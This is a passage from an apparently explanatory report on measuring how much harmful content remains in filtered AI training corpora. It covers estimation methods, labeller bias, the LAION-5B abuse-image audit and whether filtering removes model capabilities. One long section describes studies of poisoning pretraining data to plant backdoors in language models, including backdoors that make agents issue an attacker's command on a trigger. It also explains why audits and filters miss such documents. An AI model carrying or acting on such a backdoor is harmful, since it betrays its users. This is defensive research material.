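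The uncorrected machine count was biased in many settings, and its intervals often missed the true value. Coverage was close to or above 90% for all the corrected methods. When the machine's recall and specificity were both 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++, because the correction divides by the small gap between recall and the false positive rate. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of ordinary PPI. Chen, Lu and colleagues proved that in large samples PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the machine is perfect, and that a well-tuned PPI++ has the lowest variance possible for yes-or-no labels.

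They then tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. They took three pairs of models with 414 to 494 votes each, used 10% of the votes as the human sample, and had language models judge which answer was better. The table shows the average width of the 90% intervals over 1,000 random splits.

| | Interval width, in percentage points | Coverage |
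|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 | 100% |
| PPI | 35 to 44 | slightly above 90% |
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 | close to 90% |

PPI++ is clearly the best of the three, but the machine labels may have added nothing. We calculate that a simple interval from the 41 to 49 human votes alone would be about 24 to 26 points wide.

Rogan–Gladen is appealing because developers can reuse its error rates and so need fewer new labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this reuse by estimating the difference in accuracy between Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, with language models judging the answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as judge and one set of error rates for both models, Rogan–Gladen estimated that Gemma's accuracy was 33 points lower, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points lower.

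The cause was a judge that behaved differently on the two models' answers. The gap between its recall and its false positive rate was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. PPI++ with a separate human sample for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it overstated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points narrowly excluded the true value. Fiedler also showed that PPI++ loses its advantage if it uses another model's human sample. To remain unbiased, it then has to set λ to one divided by the gap between the judge's recall and false positive rate, which makes it the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

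Checking that the gap is similar for both models is useful but doesn't guarantee an accurate comparison. On mathematics questions, the data were compatible with no difference in the gap, and the models' true accuracies were within 0.3 points of each other. Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates still estimated that Gemma was 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. A developer who uses one set of error rates to compare a corpus before and after filtering takes a similar risk, because filtering changes which harmful documents the machine must detect.

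### When the human sample contains almost no harmful documents

The lowest prevalence in the simulations by Chen, Lu and colleagues was 10%. When harm is much rarer, r² is approximately the machine's recall multiplied by its precision, so a machine with many false alarms barely reduces the variance. With 95% recall, a 1% false positive rate and a prevalence of 0.1%, the machine's precision is 8.7%, and a perfectly tuned PPI++ would reduce the variance by about 8%. A thousand human labels would be as informative as about 1,090 used alone. Ordinary PPI would give an estimate with about ten times the variance of one based on the human labels alone.

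In a retained corpus where 1 in 20,000 documents is harmful, a second classifier with 80% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would reduce the variance by only 3%.

Tuning also fails when the human sample has no harmful documents, which happens in 37% of random samples of 1,000 at a prevalence of 0.1%. The covariance is then zero, so PPI++ sets λ to zero and gives an estimate of 0% with a standard error of zero. PPI's estimate is just the difference between the machine's flagged shares in the two samples, which may be negative. The exact audit bound is much more informative, because it still allows a prevalence of up to 0.3%.

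Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, show that intervals can miss the true rate more often than intended on real data with few positives. They used 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent, and labelled 2.5% of the transactions. A random sample of that size contains between five and six frauds on average. Intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.1% of the time, both for PPI and for random sampling without machine predictions.

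Three methods that used the model's predictions to choose what to label did much worse, with coverage of 63% to 82%. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model's confident mistakes contributed. The model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a fraud probability below 1%, so the methods seldom selected them. A sample that includes none of them makes both the estimate and its standard error too low, as in the earlier example of sampling a corpus by raw score.

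### How rarity changes human judgement

Human error rates can depend on how common harmful documents are. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge whether dots ranging from purple to blue were blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some purple dots blue. The same thing happened when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rare. The effect on dots persisted when the researchers warned people about it or paid them to resist it.

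Research on visual search has found the opposite effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for target objects in cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An auditor affected like Levari's participants would wrongly flag more harmless documents, while one affected like Wolfe's would miss more harmful ones.

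Feedback may partly explain the difference. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* that people widened the rare category when they weren't told whether each answer was right, and narrowed it when they were.

But a lack of feedback does not always protect against misses. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. The students got no feedback during the main task, but they knew what share of the images showed cancer. When that share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average.

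Having several people label each item did not help in this case. Majority votes of seven students had an even higher miss rate than individual students did, because voting amplifies an error that more than half of the voters make. At less extreme prevalences, voting usually reduced both kinds of error.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform for labelling medical images. In every condition, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. The researchers mixed in images with known answers, gave people feedback on those, and varied the share that showed cancer. Raising that share from 20% to 50% reduced misses on the unlabelled images but increased false alarms.

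Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers also helped. When 20% of the cells in the feedback images were cancerous, combining nine yes-or-no answers per image missed 28% of cancerous cells. Combining nine probabilities, and correcting them using the images with known answers, cut this to about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. That false alarm rate would still be far too high for an audit of a filtered corpus without a second review.

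These experiments used images, and the effects could be larger or smaller for text. Harmful documents are also far rarer in a filtered corpus than the targets were in these experiments. If 1 in 20,000 documents is harmful and each takes a minute to read, a labeller would work for about eight weeks between harmful documents.

### Seeding the audit with known documents

A developer can measure labellers' errors during the audit by mixing in documents with known labels, without telling the labellers which ones they are. The share of the known harmful documents that labellers catch estimates their recall, and the share of the known harmless ones that they flag estimates their false positive rate. The developer leaves these added documents out when counting harmful documents in the corpus.

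If labellers catch 90 of 100 seeded harmful documents, their recall is at least 82% with 97.5% confidence. Suppose they also find nothing harmful among 300,000 documents from the corpus. Combining the recall limit with a 97.5% confidence limit on the share of documents they would label harmful puts the residual prevalence below about 1 in 67,000 with 95% confidence. With perfect labels, the same audit would put it below 1 in 100,000.

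Seeds from the removed pile are easy to obtain, but the filter detected them, so people may also find them easier to recognise than the harmful documents it missed. Harmful documents that earlier audits found in the retained corpus are better seeds, although they still exclude any that the earlier labellers missed.

Seeds also make harmful documents more common in the labellers' work, which can change the behaviour the developer wants to measure. To measure the effect of rarity, a developer could randomly divide labellers into two groups and give both the same test documents. One group would see one harmful seed per ten documents, and the other would see one per thousand. If the second group catches fewer of the harmful test documents, rarity is causing misses. If it flags more of the harmless ones, rarity is leading labellers to broaden what they count as harmful.

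Comparisons of a corpus before and after filtering can be biased if labellers finish the original sample before starting on the filtered one. Applying a broader definition of harm to the second sample would make the filter look less effective than it is, while missing more harmful documents there would make it look more effective. Shuffling the two samples together lets labellers judge every document under the same conditions.

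### Disagreement over what counts as harmful

Labellers sometimes disagree because the written definition doesn't settle the case, not because one of them made a mistake. For example, two careful labellers could reasonably disagree about a news article that prints an extremist's manifesto in full, or a history of chemistry that explains how someone first made a nerve agent.

High overall agreement between labellers can hide disagreement about which documents are harmful. If two people label the same 100,000 documents, each flags 100, and they both flag 50 of the same ones, they agree on 99.9% of documents but on only a third of the 150 that either flagged. The harmful share is 0.05% if both have to flag a document and 0.15% if one is enough. Labelling more documents would make both figures more precise without bringing them closer together.

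Borderline documents probably also make up a large part of the false-alarm floor. Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest find that their labelling model's false positives are mostly close to the policy line and rarely harmless. They still count these as errors because the metric has to follow the written policy, and they use them to improve the model's instructions. They note that a measurement inflated by borderline content still reflects a worse experience for users. A developer could give borderline documents their own label and publish their share separately.

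The distinction between discussing harm and promoting it matters most, because discussion can be much more common. Mendu and colleagues estimate that about a tenth of FineWeb's pages discuss harm without promoting it. If labellers mistake 1% of those pages for promotion, that error adds about 0.1 percentage points to the measured rate.

Whether an audit should distinguish discussion of harmful content from the harmful content itself depends on the filter's purpose. For hate speech, a news report that condemns a slur is very different from a post that uses it as an insult. For weapons knowledge, a disapproving article that includes a complete method may teach a model as much as an approving one. A definition that exempts all discussion would count that article as harmless, so the measured residual could be zero while dangerous instructions remained in the corpus.

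A developer should decide before the audit how to treat quotation, reporting, fiction and technical explanation, and give labellers examples of each. If disagreements during the audit lead the developer to change the definition of harmful content, labellers need to relabel at least the affected kinds of document, including those they had labelled harmless.

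## Poisoned documents and other content too rare to sample

If a developer doubled a retained corpus by adding only harmless documents, residual prevalence would halve, but the number of harmful documents would stay the same. That number matters more than prevalence for some kinds of harm, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents on the web to teach future models a particular behaviour. It also matters more for child abuse imagery, because every image is illegal to keep and shows a real victim.

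### The 250-document experiments

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger, such as a phrase, appears in its input. Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker would control a fixed percentage of the training data. For a large model, even a small percentage is more text than an attacker could practically supply. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to create a backdoor. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

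The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smallest sizes also on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The researchers ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

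The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers detected it by measuring how much the trigger raised the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's output. An increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

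A plausible explanation is that clean documents do not contain the trigger, so training on them does not counteract what the model learns from the poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution by clean text.

Two smaller experiments had similar results. In one, the researchers continued pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model and gave it a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In both, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In the second, this was true even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

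But these are narrow behaviours, and the researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. More pretraining on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic says in its summary of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

### Results from 2026

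Later experiments support the idea that the count matters, but the number needed is not always 250. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times with different numbers of poisoned and clean examples, to see when it would learn to make hidden tool calls. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when poison was almost half of the training data. Backdoors became common from about 1,000. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this was a weak test of dilution.

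*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied a more dangerous behaviour, in which an AI agent issues an attacker's command on the user's computer. The researchers poisoned a pretraining corpus of 100 billion tokens, then trained the resulting models as agents using only clean data. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, made 32 attempts at each test prompt. It issued the command at least once on 92.7% of prompts with one kind of trigger and on 10.5% of prompts with another.

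With 2,500 poisoned documents, the less effective trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, and in a run with 20 times as much poison the trigger worked on only 0.8%, so neither figure is precise. Still, the effect was much weaker than in the 2025 study, which used a tenth as many documents. The number an attacker needs probably depends on the behaviour and on how much later training the behaviour has to survive.

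It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that the success rate of the more effective trigger rose from 13.1% for their smallest model to 92.7% for their largest. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite for poison that made models favour one company over another. After instruction tuning on clean data, models with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while those with 709 million kept less than 15%, even though the larger models had trained on more poisoned text.

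Other effects of poison do depend on its share of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that a model's general quality on clean text falls as the corrupted fraction of its training data grows.

### What a random audit would find

If 250 poisoned documents are enough for an attack, it can succeed with a tiny share of any realistic corpus. The smallest corpus in the table is about the size of the one that remained after O'Brien and colleagues applied their blocklist.

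| Documents in the corpus | Share that is poisoned | Chance that 300,000 random documents include any | Clean labels needed to rule out 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 375 million | 1 in 1.5 million | 18% | 4.5 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 4 million | 7% | 12 million |
| 10 billion | 1 in 40 million | 0.7% | 120 million |

If an audit of 300,000 documents from a corpus of a billion finds no poisoned ones, the corpus could still contain almost 10,000, which is 40 times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed. For that corpus, even the theoretical minimum that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved is about 3.6 million labels.

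High overall recall is also weak evidence that a filter caught the poisoned documents. In the example where a billion documents include a million harmful ones, missing 250 poisoned documents would lower the filter's recall by only 0.025 percentage points.

An attacker may also plant far more than 250 documents. A filter that catches 95% of 10,000 poisoned documents leaves 500. Graf and colleagues estimate that text planted in public comments could survive crawling and ordinary quality filtering on about 0.13% of Common Crawl pages, or 1.3 million pages in every billion. If an attacker planted text on all 1.3 million, a further filter would have to catch more than 99.98% of them to leave fewer than 250. Hu and colleagues likewise conclude that filters would need near-perfect recall.

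### When an attacker chooses the text

The adjusted count, EM and histogram matching work only if harmful documents score about the same in the corpus as in the test set. This may be roughly true of ordinary harmful text, since few people write insulting forum posts with a training filter in mind. An attacker has a reason to write text that the filter will miss, and Graf and colleagues assume that attackers can run the filtering tools that developers publish. A classifier with 95% recall on all known kinds of poison could therefore have zero recall on a new kind.

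If that classifier flags nothing, the corpus could still contain 250 poisoned documents or 250,000. Testing on more of the known examples would make the 95% estimate more precise but would not help distinguish these cases.

Score bands do not rely on a benchmark's recall, but if 250 of the 900 million documents in the earlier example's lowest band were poisoned, a labelled sample from that band would almost never include one. Multicalibration and capture–recapture do no better, because an attacker can write documents that fit none of the developer's groups and get past every filter.

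A random audit can find poisoned documents whatever score the filter gave them, but only if labellers recognise them. A poisoned document may look like a dull or slightly odd page and not meet the written definition of harm. If labellers might miss all of the attacker's documents, an audit that finds none puts no upper limit on how many remain, however many documents the labellers read.

The content that matters may not be in the corpus at all. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz et al. (2026) taught language models a secret that never appeared in the training data, so searching the corpus for it would have found nothing. They used poison that made up less than 0.005% of the tokens.

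### The LAION-5B audit

Illegal images are also extremely rare in training data, but child-protection organisations keep lists of the ones they know about. Developers can check every file against these lists using hashes, which are digital fingerprints. A cryptographic hash changes completely if anything in a file changes, so in practice a match means an identical file. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, can also match resized or slightly edited copies.

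LAION-5B is a public dataset of about 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with captions. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched it for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group. As Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, the search combined several methods:

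1. The team started with images that the dataset's own classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe, and checked them with PhotoDNA.
2. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection reviewed the matches and ruled out false ones.
3. The team looked for dataset entries that resembled the confirmed images, which produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates to check.
4. A classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn looked for abuse images that were not on any list, and the Canadian centre reviewed its top results.
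5. The team compared hashes stored in the dataset with exact hashes from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC).

The search found 3,226 suspected images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. LAION, the nonprofit that created the dataset, withdrew it.

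The 1,008 confirmed images made up about 1 in 5.8 million of the dataset's entries. The team examined more than 32 million entries, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. A random sample of that size would have contained only about six of the confirmed images.

LAION (2024) later released a cleaned version. It compared its stored hashes with about 16 million from the Canadian centre and the UK's Internet Watch Foundation, and with about 3,100 from Thiel. It removed the 2,236 links that matched, including the 1,008 confirmed ones. As a precaution, it also removed about 65 million entries that had both a very high unsafe score and suspicious keywords.

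### Why matching can undercount or overcount

The number of confirmed matches is a lower bound on the total. Matching misses images that nobody has listed, and exact matching also misses altered copies of listed ones. About 30% of the links that Thiel's team checked were dead, so the team could not examine some images that earlier models had trained on. Thiel guessed that the true total could be two to five times what the team found.

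LAION describes its 2,236 matches as an upper bound because many of the links are probably dead. That is reasonable for the number of working links to images its partners already knew about. But it does not support LAION's conclusion that the total number of suspected links is about one to two thousand and no larger.

The published counts suggest the lists miss a lot. The two child-protection organisations' lists account for at most 1,147 of the 2,236 matches, so at least 1,089 came only from Thiel's search of the dataset. Almost half of the links that LAION removed would therefore have passed an exact check against 16 million known hashes.

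We can also apply capture–recapture, treating the organisations' lists as one sample and Thiel's hashes as the other. The lists matched about 1,147 links and the hashes about 1,714, with about 625 in common, which gives an estimated total of 1,147 × 1,714 / 625, or about 3,150 suspected links. The real number could be higher, because Thiel relied partly on the same organisations' lists, which makes the overlap larger than if the searches were independent. It could also be lower if some of Thiel's unconfirmed images were legal.

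Perceptual matching can overcount. The user sets how similar two fingerprints must be to count as a match. A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also more unrelated images, and almost all images in a web-scale dataset are unrelated to anything on the lists.

In 2025, Amazon reported 1,098,047 suspected child sexual abuse images and videos to NCMEC after scanning public web data intended for AI training. In a letter to the US Senate, Amazon (2026) said that human review had confirmed only 4,376 of them and that it had retracted the other 1,093,671 reports. The original count was about 250 times the confirmed number. Amazon says in its yearly transparency report that it scanned billions of items. If that means at least two billion, its false positive rate was below 0.06%.

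Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how the public also misunderstood what Amazon had found. Amazon had ticked the "Generative AI" box on its reports, and press coverage treated about 380,000 of them as evidence of large numbers of AI-generated abuse images. None of them involved AI-generated material. Amazon later said that it had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold". Such a threshold is sensible for removing files, since losing a million harmless ones out of billions does little damage, but not for counting harmful ones.

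### Evidence that can support a claim

Provenance records, which show where documents came from and when, can reduce the number that need checking. If a developer can vouch for all but a million documents in a billion-document corpus, ruling out 250 poisoned documents among that million takes about 12,000 clean labels instead of 12 million, as long as labellers would recognise a poisoned document.

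A stored hash can also show that a file has not changed since the hash was computed. LAION computed its hashes in early 2023 to stop attackers from replacing the images at old links, and later reused them to find illegal images. But a hash cannot show that the original file was clean. Text from a trustworthy website may also be untrustworthy, because strangers may be able to post there. Graf and colleagues detected comment sections on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled.

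Exact matching can cover every document, so it has no sampling error. It can support the claim that a corpus contains no identical copy of anything on a given list as of a given date. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* recommends checking all future image datasets against such lists. Matching can also help find poisoned documents once someone knows what to look for, but it cannot rule out an attack that nobody has discovered.

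Targeted search is a good way to prove that something is present, as Thiel's LAION-5B audit did, but an empty search is much weaker evidence that it is absent. The audit began when an outside party sent the team a sample of suspicious entries. PhotoDNA matched none of them, but the team later found more than a thousand confirmed images elsewhere in the dataset.

Developers can also test the trained model, but ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. The 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues poisoned averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After training as agents, the poisoned models almost never issued the attacker's command without the trigger.

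A clean result for one model does not show that the corpus is safe for another. *ToxScreen* (2026) planted backdoors in models of different sizes. One type, which made models misclassify text, worked almost every time in models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, but only 2% to 15% of the time in one with 8 billion. A developer who suspects a particular trigger can test for it, but cannot test every possible trigger.

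## From an estimate to a claim about safety

A bound on the harmful documents in a retained corpus describes the corpus, not the model. To claim that filtering made a model safer, a developer needs an argument with five premises:

1. The filter's written definition covers the content that would give a model the dangerous capability or behaviour.
2. The amount of harmful content in the training data is below a stated bound.
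3. The labels behind that bound are sound.
4. A model trained on data within the bound lacks the capability or behaviour.
5. Later training, or text that users supply to the model, does not bring it back.

Sampling and careful labelling can support the second and third premises. The others need evidence about models.

### Learning from documents outside the definition

A developer filters out documents about a subject to prevent a capability, but a model can acquire that capability from other documents. Rathi and Radford point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that some text improves a model's ability in a field without containing any knowledge of that field. They also note that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from a few phrases quoted in English documents.

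*ViroBench* (2026), a set of tests on viral genetics, found that the genome model AIDO.DNA-7B was highly competitive at classifying viruses even though its training data included no viral sequences. The model probably learned from remnants of old viral infections in the genomes of other organisms. So if the definition of harmful content covers only viral sequences, a model could still learn about viruses from a corpus with a residual prevalence of zero.

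A developer can widen the definition of harmful content so that the filter removes more. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, using models that learn to predict missing parts of protein sequences. Their narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, and their widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives. In a model with 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but worsened predictions for viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. Predictions for other proteins hardly changed.

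A wider definition of harmful content can remove more ordinary text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Removing articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well as biology reduced the model's knowledge of biology more than removing biology articles alone, but it also made the model worse at those related subjects.

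Even filtering by a wide definition of harmful content can have little effect on the hazard that matters most. When Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins from the training data, their largest model became worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. The correlation between its predictions and the measured effects fell by an average of 0.124 across 31 laboratory datasets. It fell by 0.342 for retroviruses but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza, so a developer worried about pandemic influenza should not rely on the average.

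### What the bound has to cover

A bound on one corpus may not cover everything a model trains on. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and then on 50 billion in a final phase with more scientific and instructional text. The blocklist flagged 9.36% of documents in the final-phase data, slightly more than in the pretraining data. For one version of the model, a classifier reviewed the flagged final-phase documents, and the researchers replaced those it rejected with ones it approved. An audit of the pretraining corpus alone would miss any harmful documents left in the final-phase data.

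The filtered models also made slightly more than one pass through their data to match the unfiltered model's number of training tokens, so they trained twice on some of the documents that the filter missed.

The bound also depends on the choice of labeller. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same image generator on collections with different shares of unsafe images. One automatic classifier labelled 1.2% of their 7.94 million images unsafe, but 14.7% were flagged by at least one of four classifiers.

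A model trained on the "0% unsafe" collection still produced unsafe images for 16.6% of test prompts. Unsafe training images that the first classifier missed may have been the cause, so the researchers removed every image that any of the four classifiers flagged. This reduced unsafe outputs only to 13.6%, even though a majority of the classifiers held out from filtering flagged just 1.0% of the remaining images as unsafe. Missed images may explain part of the 16.6%, but probably not most of it.

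### How much capability filtering removed

Pairs of models trained with and without filtering provide direct evidence for the fourth premise. Chen and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues both used multiple-choice questions from WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, on which random guessing scores 25%. The last column gives our calculation of the share of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing that filtering removed.

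| | Unfiltered model | Filtered model | Lead over guessing removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, weapons questions | 33.7% | 30.8% | 33% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, biology questions | 52.79% | 39.91% | 46% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, biology questions without shortcuts | 43.20% | 34.68% | 47% |

Both filters reduced accuracy without a clear loss of general ability, but neither brought multiple-choice accuracy down to chance. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so we can infer little from the test about what a stronger model would have learned.

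A score above 25% does not always mean that a model knows the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the full set of biology questions, higher than their filtered model. To make guessing harder, they dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models scored at about chance on it. This result is better evidence that the models lacked the knowledge, but it covers only the facts in the test.

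Neither study measured its residual prevalence with a random audit, so we can't tell how much of the remaining accuracy came from documents the filter missed, how much from related harmless text, and how much from good guessing.

### Larger models

Several studies find that filtering has a bigger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford filtered medical text and asked how much training compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing whole documents had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of about 30. Removing individual tokens had the same effect as cutting it by a factor of more than 7,000. Both factors were smaller for smaller models.

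*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and Maiwald and colleagues found it in protein models with up to 3 billion parameters.

These results measure the gap between a filtered model and an unfiltered one of the same size. But a safety claim is about what the filtered model can do, which can improve even as the gap widens. For example, between the smallest and largest protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained, the correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it.

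Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

### How much harmful text is too much

To choose a bound, a developer needs to know how capability changes with the amount of harmful content that gets through. Shilov and colleagues measured this with a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They treated Spanish as the harmful content and varied how much of it the filter missed. With ordinary filtering, the model's Spanish improved quickly even when only a small share of the Spanish text got through.

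Rathi and Radford found a similar pattern when they randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels. A small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective when the rate was low, but mattered less when it was already high. Lowering the threshold to catch more medical text made weak classifiers useful again, but it also removed more harmless text, which made the models worse overall.

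The image study by Friedrich and colleagues separated the share of unsafe images from the number of unsafe images. This table shows six of the study's seven main training collections.

| Unsafe share of training images | Size of collection | Unsafe images | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 8 million | 0 | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | about 8 million | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 1.2% | 1 million | 12,100 | 21.5% |
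| 5% | about 8 million | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | about 8 million | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 9.6% | 1 million | 96,000 | 26.2% |

The same 96,000 unsafe images led to more unsafe outputs when they made up 9.6% of the collection than when they made up 1.2%. With the share held at 1.2%, reducing the number of unsafe images from 96,000 to 12,100 made no statistically significant difference. A much smaller collection of 100,000 images, also 1.2% unsafe, did worse, possibly because it lacked variety.

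Every model trained for 100,000 steps of 256 images, or 25.6 million image views. Unsafe images made up 1.2% of each collection, so they accounted for about 310,000 of those views whichever collection was used. The smaller collection repeated each image more often. The comparison therefore shows that the number of different unsafe images mattered little, but it does not show whether the number of views mattered.

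In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model for twice as long on a collection with 0.6% unsafe images, which doubled the number of times it saw unsafe images. Its rate of unsafe outputs rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. Doubling the share of unsafe images to 1.2% without training for longer added 1.6 percentage points. This is good evidence that the share mattered more than the number of views, though it rests on a single doubling.

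In the poisoning experiments, by contrast, the number of documents mattered more than their share. The two results may be compatible. Safe images also teach a generator how to respond to a prompt about, say, a fight, so they counteract the unsafe ones, whereas clean text does not counteract a secret trigger. Dangerous technical facts could resemble either case, so a developer who doesn't know which applies should bound both the share and the number of documents that contain them.

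In the image study, the first unsafe images had the largest effect. Raising their share of the training data from 0% to 1.2% added about 3.4 percentage points of unsafe outputs for each percentage point of unsafe images, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% added only about 0.2. But the lowest nonzero share tested was 0.6%, which is 120 times the residual of 1 in 20,000 in the billion-document example. If the early slope continued down to that residual, the remaining images would add about 0.02 points, far less than the variation of up to 0.4 points between repeated training runs. For this kind of harm, reducing such a low residual further would probably achieve very little.

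We cannot assume the same for technical knowledge, where a model might learn a fact completely from one clear document. None of these studies measured a dangerous capability with as little harmful content remaining as a web-scale audit might certify.

### Training methods that tolerate missed documents

Some training methods weaken the link between missed documents and capability. Shilov and colleagues reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. In their Spanish experiment, training worked as follows:

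1. Text labelled as Spanish changes only the reserved part.
2. For some of the text known to be English, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
3. Unlabelled text, including Spanish that the classifier missed, can change any part.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

Missed Spanish text mostly changed the reserved part of the model, probably because that part had already begun to specialise in Spanish. When the classifier missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, the final model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. With ordinary filtering, all 144 million tokens would have contributed to the final model's Spanish ability.

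Roland and colleagues use a similar method with a separate removable module for each subject. They tested an 800-million-parameter model on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. When only part of the target data had labels, this method removed capabilities far better than filtering did.

With these methods, a developer could justify a safety claim with a looser bound on missed documents. However, the model also trains on the documents that the classifier caught, so the claim depends on the network having kept the unwanted knowledge in the part that the developer deletes, rather than on a low residual. This needs testing in larger models, since Shilov and colleagues measured leakage only in models with up to 64 million parameters.

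### Knowledge and behaviour

Filtering seems to work better at keeping harmful knowledge out of a model than at preventing harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, so removing those documents can keep a model from learning them. A tendency to be toxic or to go along with harmful requests does not depend on precise facts, and a model can develop it from many kinds of text. O'Brien and colleagues also note that earlier models trained on data filtered for toxicity were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data.

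The image study partly fits this explanation. Friedrich and colleagues reported that the rates of nudity and sexual content in the outputs closely tracked the share of unsafe training images, but the rates of hateful and self-harm images did not. A model may need examples to draw a naked body, whereas it can make a humiliating scene by combining harmless elements.

Some unsafe behaviour also comes from outside the filtered corpus. When none of the training images were labelled unsafe, 16.6% of the generator's outputs were still unsafe. Replacing its text encoder, a separately trained component that interprets prompts, with one designed for safety cut that rate to 9.6%. Training on real photographs instead of synthetic images, again with none labelled unsafe, raised it to 23.1%. A claim that a behaviour is absent therefore can't rest on the corpus alone, even if the residual is zero.

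### Bringing the capability back

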